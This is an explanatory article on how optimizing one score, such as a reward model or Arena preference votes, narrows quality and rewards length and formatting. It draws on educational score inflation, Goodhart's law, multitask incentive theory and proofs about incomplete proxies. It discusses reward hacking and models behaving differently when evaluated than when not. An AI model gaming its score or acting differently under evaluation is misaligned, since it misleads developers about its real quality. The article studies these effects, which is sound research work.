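# How optimizing a single score narrows quality and rewards surface style

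## What does it mean to optimize a single score?

Optimizing a single score means changing a system, or choosing among systems, so that one number goes up. In artificial intelligence (AI), the number usually represents how good a language model's answers are. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which are programs that are trained on large amounts of text and write replies to prompts. Developers need such a number because a model can write millions of answers, too many for people to read.

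Optimizing a single score tends to shift effort away from qualities the score leaves out. It can also raise the score by making answers longer, more heavily formatted or warmer in tone without improving their content. Evidence for one of these effects is not evidence for the other.

### Quality as a list, a score as one number

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together. The reply can be accurate or wrong, cautious or reckless, brief or rambling, kind or curt. Each pair describes a dimension of quality, which is one way an answer can be better or worse. An answer's quality is then a list of values, q1, q2, q3 and so on, one for each dimension.

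A score combines some of the dimensions on that list into one number. The simplest method is a weighted sum, w1·q1 + w2·q2 + …, where a weight of zero omits a dimension. A proxy score is a number that people measure in place of the quality they actually want, such as the share of exam questions a model gets right or the share of users who click a thumbs-up button.

Most proxy scores also respond to surface style, which is the features of an answer that can change while its claims stay the same: length, headings, bold text, lists, emojis and tone. Substance is what the answer claims and does, including its correctness, relevance, safety and usefulness. Style can be part of quality, since a reader in a hurry has good reason to want a short reply. It is a problem only because it can change a score when the substance hasn't changed.

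There are three common ways to optimize a score. In training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In selection, a developer generates many candidates, which may be answers to one prompt or whole versions of a model, and keeps the one with the highest score. This is called best-of-n, where n is the number of candidates. People at a company can also optimize a score by hand, by rewriting the model's instructions, changing its training data or adjusting the product until the score improves.

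### Votes, judges and reward models

Many of the scores in use start from preference votes. A person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. To turn a pile of such votes into a ranking, analysts usually fit the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor a single strength number. If A has strength a and B has strength b, the probability that A wins is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)).

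The probability that one side wins is the logistic function of its lead in strength. Equal strengths give each side a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives the stronger side about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives it about 88%. The fitting procedure finds the strengths that make the observed wins and losses most probable. Its only input is who beat whom, so a vote for the correct answer counts the same as a vote for the better-looking one, unless analysts add terms for style to the formula.

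Human votes are slow and expensive. A cheaper substitute is an AI judge, a language model that developers prompt to grade answers or choose between two. Developers can also train a reward model on past preference votes to predict which answer people would prefer. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, which can serve as the score in training.

The training itself is often reinforcement learning, a method in which a system tries things out and an algorithm makes the better-scoring attempts more likely in future. With a reward model built from human votes, the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, writes the aim as

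expected reward − λ × (distance from the original model).

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a statistical measure of how far the new model's answers have moved from what the original model would have written. The number λ sets how heavily training penalizes that distance. A large λ keeps the model close to where it started, while a small one lets it move further to increase the reward. Gans, an economist, points out that a developer could instead leave the original model unchanged, sample several answers each time it is used, and keep the one with the highest score. Both approaches optimize the same score, the first during training and the second during use.

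### Narrowing and score inflation

Narrowing, or dimensional narrowing, is the loss of effort or performance on dimensions of quality that the optimized score omits or underweights. An audit measure independently measures the same quality as the score but has not been optimized. Score inflation is the part of a gain on the optimized score that the audit measure does not match. If the score rises by 10 points and the audit measure rises by 4 on the same scale, 6 points of the gain are inflation.

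Narrowing and inflation can each occur without the other. Suppose a developer trains a model on a score for factual accuracy, and a fresh set of questions confirms that accuracy has improved, but the answers have become curt and hard to follow. Quality has narrowed, but the score isn't inflated because the gain in accuracy is real. Now suppose a model learns to add headings and bold text to every reply. Voters like the look and its score rises, while its accuracy, safety and clarity stay the same. The score has inflated without any dimension of quality getting worse.

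The idea of score inflation comes from educational testing, and Daniel Koretz, an American education researcher, did much of the work on it. A high-stakes test is one whose results have consequences for students, teachers or schools. *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) explains that gains on such a test are usually checked by comparing them with the trend on an audit test, which covers a similar body of knowledge but has lower stakes.

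An early check of this sort took place in a large, high-poverty urban school district in the United States. The district used one commercial test, "Test C", until 1986, and then switched to another, "Test B". *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) examined the district's third-grade results in grade equivalents, a scale on which 4.3 means the level of a typical pupil three months into fourth grade. In the district's own figures, the median school scored 4.25 in mathematics on the old test in 1986, dropped to 3.7 when the new test arrived, and was back at 4.3 by 1990.

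In 1990 the researchers gave the old test again, to 840 students in 36 schools. The median school scored 3.83, about four months below its 1986 level. Scores had recovered only on the test the schools were preparing students for. Roughly 750 students took both tests that year. In mathematics, the median student was at the 67th percentile nationally on the high-stakes test and at the 51st on the other, based on norms from about the same date.

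Lack of effort on a test that didn't count is a poor explanation for the 16-point gap. The researchers gave other students a parallel version of Test B, also without consequences, and the scores were within two percentile points of the official ones. The evidence of inflation was weaker in reading, where the median student was at the 42nd percentile on one test and the 38th on the other, and the grade equivalents were identical. The size of the inflation evidently depends on the subject, even within one district.

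Score inflation can also exaggerate a real gain. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) found that fourth-grade reading scores on the state's high-stakes test rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations between 1994 and 1998, depending on the group of students. On the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a low-stakes federal test, scores rose by 0.13 to 0.15. Texan children were reading better, but by much less than their state test scores indicated.

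More recent gaps are smaller. From 2009 to 2024, state test trends ran ahead of the federal test by about 0.05 standard deviations in every two-year period, according to reardon, Ho and Min (2026) in *Two Watches*. They caution that some of the gap could reflect real progress on material that only the state tests cover. Phelps (2017), in *The "Teaching to the Test" Family of Fallacies*, rejects the inflation account outright, calling it a fallacy that high stakes produce artificial gains. A gap between two tests is a reason to suspect inflation, but a weaker one if the tests measure different things.

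### How narrowing can turn into inflation

Koretz and Béguin describe a test as a collection of performance elements and give each element two weights. Its test weight is how much the score changes when performance on that element changes (the partial derivative of the score). Its inference weight is how much the element matters to the conclusion people draw from the score. An element can matter to the conclusion but be missing from the test, or affect the score but be irrelevant to the conclusion, as skill with a particular question format usually is.

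Teachers under pressure can exploit both mismatches. Reallocation moves teaching time to the topics the test covers. Students' improvement on those topics may be real, but if the neglected topics matter to the conclusion drawn from the score, the overall score overstates what students know. Non-substantive coaching trains students on features of the test that don't matter, for example by teaching them to eliminate wrong options in multiple-choice questions. This distorts even the estimate of how well students know the tested topic.

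Reallocation resembles narrowing, and this kind of coaching resembles the exploitation of surface style. Whether a score is inflated depends on what it is claimed to measure. The score of the curt but accurate model above is a sound measure of accuracy. If the developer publishes it as a measure of overall quality, it is inflated, because overall quality includes the clarity the model lost, which the score doesn't measure.

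### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) quotes a popular paraphrase: "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure."

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the law into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial variants. The regressional variant is the mildest and the hardest to avoid. If a score equals quality plus random error, the top-scoring answers tend to be both good and lucky. When quality and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, an answer that scores two points above the mean is expected to be only one point above the mean in quality. Picking high-scoring answers still improves quality, but by less than the difference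 in scores.

In the extremal variant, optimization reaches unusual answers for which the old link between score and quality no longer holds, so quality can fall. This variant and the previous one both matter for training and for best-of-n selection. The adversarial variant matters when a company tunes a product towards a public ranking. The company wants a high place, while the people who run the ranking want to know which model is best. The company may find an overlooked cause of votes, such as length, and increase it. The causal variant, in which an intervention itself breaks the link between score and goal, arises mainly in the same way, when someone raises the score directly without advancing the goal.

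### A worked example with three answers

Gans gives a small example of the extremal case. A model can respond to a prompt with one of three answers, whose true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. Each also has a value for a feature that the score rewards although it has no bearing on quality. Gans calls this the spurious score, and surface style is a natural reading of it. The values are 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. The proxy score is 0.6 times quality plus 0.4 times style:

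| Answer | How often the model gives it | Quality | Style | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Before any optimization, the score looks trustworthy. Its correlation with quality is about 0.88 across the answers the model gives, because the third answer appears only once in fifty tries and the score ranks the other two correctly. Average quality is 0.49 × 0.9 + 0.49 × 0.6 + 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.743.

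Yet the third answer has the highest score, by a margin of 0.02. A procedure that always finds the top score will always return it, and average quality falls from 0.743 to 0.4. On the way there, quality first gets better. The same three answers give these averages when a developer draws several at random and keeps the highest scorer:

| Answers drawn | Chance of ending with the third answer | Average score | Average quality |
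|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.626 | 0.762 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.637 | 0.466 |
| No limit | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

With four draws, the main effect is to replace the second answer with the first, which is an improvement. With a hundred, the batch nearly always includes the rare stylish answer, which wins whenever it appears. Training follows a similar path as λ shrinks. By Gans's formula, average quality is about 0.86 at λ = 0.03 and about 0.55 at λ = 0.005, and it approaches 0.4 as λ goes to zero. The average score rises the whole way, so a developer who watched only the score could not tell when quality started to fall.

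## Why does effort leave the qualities a score omits?

Effort is limited and a score rewards only what it measures, so effort shifts away from the qualities the score omits. Economists developed this explanation for employees with several duties. AI researchers later adapted it to systems that maximize a programmed goal, and then to language models. The central proofs hold under their stated assumptions, but some claims based on them are too strong.

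### Paying for one task among several

In economics, a principal is someone who wants work done, such as an employer, and an agent is the person who does it. In standard models of incentive pay, the agent had a single task, so a larger bonus led to more work. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) considers an agent with several tasks, where a bonus for one can draw attention away from the rest.

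One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to teach the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, speaking and writing. In the model, a teacher divides effort between basic skills, which a test measures with some error, and higher-order thinking, which no test measures. The teacher earns a fixed sum plus a bonus of α for each point of measured performance. The bonus that gives the school and the teacher the largest combined benefit is

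α = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on basic skills and thinking skills, respectively. The C terms describe how the teacher's cost of effort changes. The teacher gives up C₁₂/C₂₂ units of effort on thinking skills for each extra unit on basic skills. The denominator shrinks the bonus when test scores are noisy (large σ²) and the teacher dislikes uncertain pay (large r).

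Suppose the test has no error, which makes the denominator 1, and both kinds of effort are worth 1 per unit. If each extra unit of effort on basic skills reduces effort on thinking skills by half a unit, the best bonus is 0.5. If it reduces that effort by a whole unit, the best bonus is zero, even though the test is perfect. Teaching one skill can also make the other easier to teach. If an extra unit of effort on basic skills adds half a unit of effort on thinking skills, the best bonus is 1.5, which is more than the effort on basic skills is worth by itself.

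The case for weak incentives is clearest in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example of a contractor who renovates a home. The owner can check whether the job finishes on time but cannot measure courtesy or attention to detail, and a job done with no care is worth nothing. The burden of the work on the contractor depends only on the total hours. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed payment is best here. Any bonus for punctuality would make an hour spent on speed pay better than an hour spent on care, so the contractor would spend no time on care. With a fixed payment, the contractor gains nothing by favouring either task and is willing to divide the hours as the owner asks.

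This result assumes that the contractor will do some work without a bonus. People often enjoy working up to a point, and Holmstrom and Milgrom build that into the cost of effort. In training, a rough counterpart is the penalty that Gans writes as λ, which keeps a model close to its original behaviour. A large λ weakens the score's influence, much as a small bonus does, but it protects the omitted qualities only to the extent that the original model's answers already have them.

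The evidence in the 1991 paper is about the contracts firms choose. In the electronics industry, how hard it was to measure individual sales best predicted whether a firm employed its own sales force or used independent representatives. Fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit incentive pay. Both patterns fit the theory, but neither is a direct measure of how workers divided their effort.

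### When optimization runs to its limit

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) study what happens when an AI system keeps optimizing an incomplete goal. They describe the world as a list of attributes that a person values. More of any attribute is better, but each one uses limited resources. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The system maximizes a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes.

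They prove (Theorem 1) that if the process settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its lowest possible value there. Suppose an omitted attribute were still above that value. The system could lower it slightly without changing the proxy, then use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the state wasn't final.

They illustrate the model with a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and total value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, which represents limits on users' attention and on space in the interface. The proxy contains only revenue, which is easy to measure, and engagement, which is harder. It leaves out diversity, which is also hard to measure, and well-being,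 which is the hardest of the four.

Suppose the system starts with 5 of each attribute and no attribute can fall below zero. If it raises revenue and engagement together and uses all the available resources, it passes through these states:

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.00 | 5.00 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 6.00 | 3.74 | 12.0 | 19.5 |
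| 6.50 | 2.78 | 13.0 | 18.6 |
| 7.00 | 1.00 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| 7.07 | 0.00 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The first two points of proxy gain lower total value by only half a point. The last 0.14 points lower it by almost two, because revenue and engagement are already so high that raising them further takes far more from the other attributes.

Five of each is the best possible state, so any movement away from it lowers total value. Starting instead with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being uses the same resources and gives a total value of 16. From there, an even shift towards the proxy first raises total value to 20 and then lowers it to 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same pattern in their own run, where total value rises, levels off and then falls, whichever pair of attributes they put in the proxy.

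Theorem 2 shows that optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes total value down to any chosen level, however low, if a condition called compactness holds and at least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor. Compactness means roughly that moving far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every u, the feasible states whose total value is at least u must form a closed and bounded set, ignoring the floors.

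The set of feasible states worth at least u is closed and bounded, so one of these states gives the proxy its highest value within the set. From that state, the system can still cut an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise the proxy further. The proxy's maximum over all feasible states therefore lies outside the set, among states worth less than u.

In the recommender example, total value can't fall without limit because the constraint uses squares. A diversity of −3 uses as many resources as a diversity of 3, so the system gains nothing by pushing diversity below zero. Total value therefore stops falling at 14.1, even if the floor is much lower. It could fall without limit only if lowering attributes kept freeing resources, however far they dropped.

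Diminishing returns are one reason compactness might hold. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the value gained per unit of resources used on it. Compactness follows if every attribute's sensitivity shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows, attributes contribute separately to value and to resource use, and the resources needed for an extra unit never fall close to zero.

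They also examine two remedies. If the system holds every omitted attribute constant, any gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain. Alternatively, a person can revise the proxy at regular intervals to include the attributes with the highest sensitivity at the time. This guarantees improvement if the steps are small enough and the system doesn't waste resources. But the person has to know the state of the attributes outside the proxy, which were often omitted because they are hard to measure.

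### Which qualities lose the most?

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to language models. Reward hacking is the exploitation of gaps in a score. They argue that it is a structural result of optimization that no patch can remove, and they rest their main proof on four axioms:

- Quality has at least two dimensions.
- The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than quality has.
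- The system's behaviour responds to the evaluation.
- The system has a limited budget of effort to divide among the dimensions.

More effort on a dimension always improves it, but with diminishing returns. True quality is a weighted sum of the dimensions. Wang and Huang then assume that a trained model behaves as if it were maximizing a different weighted sum, with these effective weights:

scored dimension: g × (weight in the score) + (1 − g) × (true weight)

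unscored dimension: (1 − g) × (true weight).

The number g lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the score, rather than the developer's real aims, drives the model's behaviour. Wang and Huang call it the alignment gap and write it as λ, which Gans uses for something else. They don't assume that a model literally calculates such a sum. A developer would estimate g by comparing the model's behaviour when it is being evaluated and when it isn't.

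Under Proposition 1, every unscored dimension gets no more effort than it would under the ideal split, and true quality is lower as a result. The proof uses the ratio of each dimension's effective weight to its true weight, which is 1 − g for unscored dimensions and always higher for scored ones. If an unscored dimension got more effort than is ideal, every dimension with a higher ratio would too, and the total would exceed the budget.

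The effect can be large. In a simple example, two dimensions have equal true value but only one is in the score, and output on each is the square root of the effort spent on it. If g = 0.8, the effective weights are 1 and 0.2. The best plan divides effort in proportion to the squares of these weights, so the scored dimension gets 25 times as much effort as the other.

| Out of 100 units of effort | Ideal split | Split under the score |
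|---|---|---|
| Effort on the scored dimension | 50 | 96 |
| Effort on the unscored dimension | 50 | 4 |
| Output on the scored dimension | 7.07 | 9.81 |
| Output on the unscored dimension | 7.07 | 1.96 |
| True quality | 14.14 | 11.77 |

The measured score rises by 39%, while true quality falls by 17% and output on the unscored dimension falls by 72%. This is not score inflation in the strict sense, because the gain on the scored dimension is real.

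### The distortion index

Wang and Huang divide each effective weight by the true weight and call the result the distortion index. They present it as a way to predict, before deployment, which qualities a model will neglect. A developer could find the weights in the score by differentiating a reward model, which means computing how its output changes as an answer changes. The developer could ask experts for the true weights.

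Their Corollary 1(b), that a scored dimension with an index above 1 gets more effort than is ideal, is false as stated. For example, three dimensions could have equal true weights of 1 and effective weights of 1.1, 3 and 0.5, again with square-root output. The squared effective weights are 1.21, 9 and 0.25, so the dimension with an index of 1.1 gets 1.21/10.46 of the effort, or about 12%, while its ideal share is 33%.

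Comparing each weight with its own true value is a mistake when all the dimensions share one budget. A dimension gains effort only if its index is high relative to the others. With equal true weights and square-root output, the threshold is the root mean square of all the indices, about 1.87 here. Corollary 1(c), which holds that a scored dimension with an index below 1 gets too little effort, fails for the same reason. If two equally valued dimensions have effective weights of 0.9 and 0.2, the first gets 95% of the effort even though its index is below 1.

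Proposition 1 still holds, as does the conclusion that unscored dimensions have the lowest index. The index can still rank equally valued qualities by how much the score favours them. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting reward models, includes a tool based on the index but defines it differently. Its version measures how few of a developer's test questions cover a given quality, compared with the quality they cover best. A high value therefore indicates neglect, whereas in Wang and Huang's version a low value does.

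Wang and Huang also use the index to explain why models write long answers. They argue that length has an index above 1 when a score rewards it but the developer values conciseness. But their model requires every dimension to have a positive true weight, and length has no positive weight for someone who wants short answers. Padding is better treated as surface style than as a quality that gets too much effort.

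They go too far again in arguing that a judge that returns one overall number covers only one dimension of quality. If that number equalled the true weighted sum of all the dimensions, maximizing it would produce the ideal split of effort. Narrowing comes from missing or wrong weights, which a single number can easily hide but doesn't make inevitable.

### What if the budget grows or skills transfer?

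The losses above assume a fixed amount of total effort. For people, effort means time and attention. For a language model, Wang and Huang point to the finite computation available for each answer, but training can also make a model more capable, which has the same effect as increasing total effort. In the two-dimension case, 44% more total effort brings true quality back to 14.14, even though 96% of the effort still goes to the scored dimension. But bringing the unscored dimension back to 7.07 takes thirteen times the original total.

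An omitted quality can improve while a model trains on a score that ignores it. The theory predicts only that it will improve less than it would have under a better score. Comparing the model before and after training can miss this loss. A fairer test would compare two models that start out the same and get the same amount of training, but on different scores.

The proofs also assume that work on one dimension doesn't help another, but practice in careful reasoning might make answers both more accurate and more coherent. Suppose each unit of effort on the scored dimension also counts as a fifth of a unit on the unscored one. The ideal split then puts about 69% of the effort on the scored dimension and gives a true quality of 15.0. Under the same effective weights as before, all the effort goes to the scored dimension and true quality is 14.5. The loss is under 4%, compared with 17% when nothing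 transfers.

If half the effort spent on the scored dimension transfers to the omitted one, the loss disappears, because the ideal plan is then also to put all effort into the scored dimension. This is a counterexample to Wang and Huang, who accept that related skills reduce the distortion but hold that some under-investment persists as long as the relation is imperfect. Transfer also undermines Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 1, whose proof assumes that every cut in an omitted attribute frees resources. When an omitted quality is partly a by-product of the scored one, cutting it further may free no resources, so it can stay well above its minimum.

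In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, the best bonus rises when one task makes the other easier. How much narrowing to expect from a particular score therefore depends on which skills compete and which support each other, which is an empirical question.

### More tools, more gaps

Wang and Huang argue that the problem gets worse for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers and code interpreters. Each tool adds a dimension of quality, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If all pairs interact, 10 tools create at least 55 dimensions and 100 tools create at least 5,050. An evaluation that covers five dimensions per tool would include 50 of the 55 for 10 tools, but only 500 of the 5,050 for 100 tools.

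In general, the share of qualities that evaluation covers falls towards zero if the evaluation budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. Wang and Huang consider such slow growth realistic, because each new tool takes about the same effort to add but has to be tested with all the earlier ones. This is plausible, although many pairs may barely affect the result.

Their further claim, that reward hacking then grows without bound, doesn't follow. In a larger version of the earlier example, with equally valued dimensions and effective weights of 1 and 0.2, a score that covers half the dimensions reduces true quality by 17%. One that covers a fifth reduces it by 25%, but one that covers 1% reduces it by only 7%, because the other 99% of dimensions keep the same weights relative to one another.

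### Does narrowing leave people worse off?

Maximizing a proxy can still improve on the starting point. Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's compactness condition fails to identify when optimizing a proxy does harm. He shares their worry about proxies but thinks their reason for it is wrong.

He argues that the condition is too weak in one respect. Suppose people value happiness, x, and beauty, y, equally. Neither can be negative, and resources limit them to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, so compactness holds. A system that maximizes happiness alone ends with x at about 4.25 and y at zero, for a total value of about 4.25. That is worse than starting with 3 of each, worth 6, but better than starting with 2 of each, worth 4. The loss is limited because beauty cannot fall below its floor of zero. Theorem 2 guarantees harm only when floors are low enough, and in reality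 they may not be.

Neth also finds the condition too strong. Compactness fails for every measure of value that has a lower limit, yet proxies can still do harm under such measures. He shows this by passing total value in the same example through an S-shaped function that stays between 0 and 1. The ranking of states doesn't change, and maximizing happiness still leads to a state far from the best one.

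He proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance requires every best possible state to have at least one omitted feature above its floor. Together with Theorem 1, it implies that fully optimizing the proxy never reaches a best possible state. Actual Balance, a stronger condition, requires that some omitted feature is above its floor now, and that every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the present one. Fully optimizing the proxy then leaves people worse off than doing nothing.

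In the recommender example, Actual Balance holds if each attribute starts at 5, for a total value of 20, because every state with zero diversity is worth less. The best such state has about 5.77 of each of the other three attributes and is worth 17.3. If each attribute starts at 3, for a total value of 12, the condition fails, and optimizing the proxy raises total value to 14.1.

Neth's criticism of compactness is correct on both counts. Actual Balance is a better condition, but it comes close to assuming its conclusion. Theorem 1 already establishes that omitted features fall to their minimum values, and Actual Balance adds only the assumption that this would be worse than the present. The condition is still useful because it lets a developer ask, for each omitted quality, whether any gain elsewhere could make up for losing it completely. For a chatbot, the answer is probably no for safety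 and may well be yes for a friendly tone. Actual Balance also has the same limits as Theorem 1, including the assumption that skills don't transfer. As Neth acknowledges, the results describe the long run and don't show how soon the harm begins.

He also notes that the model covers only proxies that leave features out. A proxy might instead include every feature but weight them wrongly. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They prove that for any state in which no attribute can rise without another falling, some proxy that values every attribute will lead there. In their example, a system running a restaurant values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. With the wrong trade-off between the two, it can end up serving as many meals as possible to customers who get no satisfaction.

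The harm is milder in the recommender example. If the proxy includes all four attributes but counts revenue four times, the system ends with revenue at about 9.2 and the others at 2.3, for a total value of 16.1. This is better than the 14.1 from omitting two attributes, but well short of 20. Adding dimensions to a score therefore helps only if their weights are roughly right. Cross and colleagues prove that harmful weightings exist but acknowledge that they haven't shown how likely training is to produce one.

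One response to all these results is to optimize less. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches that conclusion from a different model, in which a fixed goal rewards outcomes regardless of how the system achieves them. Under its conditions, a sufficiently capable system tends to cause a catastrophe unless its designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Simple or random behaviour is safe, and limiting the system's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. The analysis is about extremely capable systems, so it gives little evidence about how much clarity or tact today's chatbots lose in training.

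Neth suggests optimizing a proxy until true value starts to fall, then stopping to build a better proxy. He points out that people would have to notice the fall, which may come late or have other causes. An audit measure wouldn't necessarily help, because it checks the same quality as the score. Developers would need separate measures of the qualities the score omits.

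## How much does style move human votes?

Length, formatting and tone affect which answer people vote for. When two models are equally strong, a typical difference in length or formatting changes the chance of winning by a few percentage points. That is a small effect on a single vote, but it can move a model many places in a ranking.

Most of these estimates come from votes on whatever answers the models gave, so longer answers may have won partly because they were better. Two experiments avoid this problem by using answers whose errors the researchers knew. In both, ordinary voters missed many factual errors.

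### How Arena collects votes

The best-known source of votes is Arena, a public website where people compare AI models. The research group LMSYS launched it in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became a company called LMArena, which is now called Arena. Arena (2026) reports more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes.

In the site's battle mode, a user types a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. The user picks one, declares a tie or marks both as bad, and only then learns the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names appear don't count towards the ranking. Users write their own prompts, so there is no list of correct answers to check the votes against.

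Arena filters its votes before fitting the Bradley-Terry model that produces the ranking. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) describes three filters. The first targets over-represented prompts and removes about 10% of votes. The second targets prompts that try to make a model reveal its identity, and the third removes users whose voting patterns are statistically anomalous.

In March 2026 Arena began turning one in ten ordinary chats with a single model into a battle between two random models, and in May it began counting the votes from these battles. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that these votes favored the answer on the left and models from the same organization as the one that had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena corrects for both biases by adding terms to the Bradley-Terry formula, as it does for style.

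### Adding style to the regression

The ordinary Bradley-Terry model predicts a vote from A's lead in strength, a − b, alone. LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, a blog post from August 2024, added four style features to that lead:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)).

Each z is the difference between the two answers in one feature: length, or the number of lists, headers or bold passages. Each γ, a style coefficient, measures how much that difference adds to A's lead. The fitting procedure estimates the strengths and the style coefficients together. The new a and b are estimates of how the models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting.

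For length, the difference is

z₁ = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B).

LMSYS counts length in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative, so a 20-token gap comes to 0.02 between answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 40 and 20 tokens. The other three features use the same formula with counts of lists, headers and bold passages. LMSYS then normalizes all four so that their coefficients can be compared.

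### The August 2024 results

LMSYS fitted the regression with length and formatting together, and then with each alone:

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If the normalized features have a variance of one and the models are equally strong, an answer that is one standard deviation longer than its rival has a lead of 0.249, which gives it a 56% chance of winning. An answer two standard deviations longer has a 62% chance. An answer that is one standard deviation ahead only in its number of lists has less than a 51% chance, and one that is ahead by that much on all four features has about a 58% chance.

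LMSYS concluded that length was the dominant factor and formatting was secondary. But the coefficient for lists is more than three times as large when length is left out of the regression. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so it is hard to tell from the votes whether people liked the length or the lists.

The effect on the ranking was much more visible. Arena gives models the same rank when their scores are statistically too close to separate, and five models shared sixth place before the adjustment. Afterwards they were spread from 4th to 18th:

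| Model | No style control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Small coefficients can have this effect because a model with a wordy, heavily formatted style has an advantage in nearly every battle, and many of its rivals are almost equally strong. But style didn't decide everything, since the top model, ChatGPT-4o-latest, stayed first in every version.

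LMSYS warned that its analysis was observational. For example, explaining the reasoning step by step may make an answer both longer and better, and the regression would then attribute some of the benefit of good reasoning to length.

### Newer estimates from Arena

The models in that table are long out of date, but the effect of length on Arena changed little over the following year. In April 2025 the length coefficient was 0.238, in a regression that also included tone and emojis. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers votes from April to July 2025, found that the style coefficients were fairly stable. But in August 2025 LMArena noticed that style had different effects on answers from web-search models, and made the ordinary Bradley-Terry model the default for the search ranking.

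An independent analysis by Liu (2026) used 140,000 public Arena votes from 2025 to test how well style alone predicts the winner. Liu measured 11 features, including word count, bold text and sentence length, and ignored what the answers said. A predictor built on these features ranked a random win above a random loss 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was about 73% when one competing model was much stronger than the other and 58.5% when the two had nearly equal win rates. Much of style's predictive power therefore seems to come from stronger models writing in a different style from weaker ones.

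Style evidently has some influence when models are evenly matched, but other factors mostly decide the winner. Liu's conclusion that formatting decides these contests is too strong, since 58.5% is not far above chance.

### Estimates from other voters

Scale AI, a data company, runs a similar ranking in its chat application, where it occasionally asks users to compare two answers mid-conversation. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other answer won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. The figures don't add up to 100%, presumably because users can also rate both answers as good or both as bad. A gap of 2,000 tokens is very large, roughly 1,500 English words, and these raw figures aren't adjusted for which models wrote the answers.

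When Scale AI accounted for model strength, users still preferred longer and more heavily formatted answers. They also preferred answers that took longer to load. The company suggests that people may associate a longer wait with deeper thought, but acknowledges that other differences between the answers could explain the pattern. Controlling for length, formatting and loading time moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth. Controlling for formatting alone raised OpenAI's o3, which often returned plain text, from ninth to fifth.

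The newest large estimate comes from Compar:IA, a voting site run by the French government. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 127,000 French-language votes on 116 models, using data released in July 2026. The regression includes model identity, formatting, length and several measures of language. The last column below converts the results into the chance of winning against an equally strong model.

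| One standard deviation more of | Change in the odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary variety | +16.8% | 53.9% |
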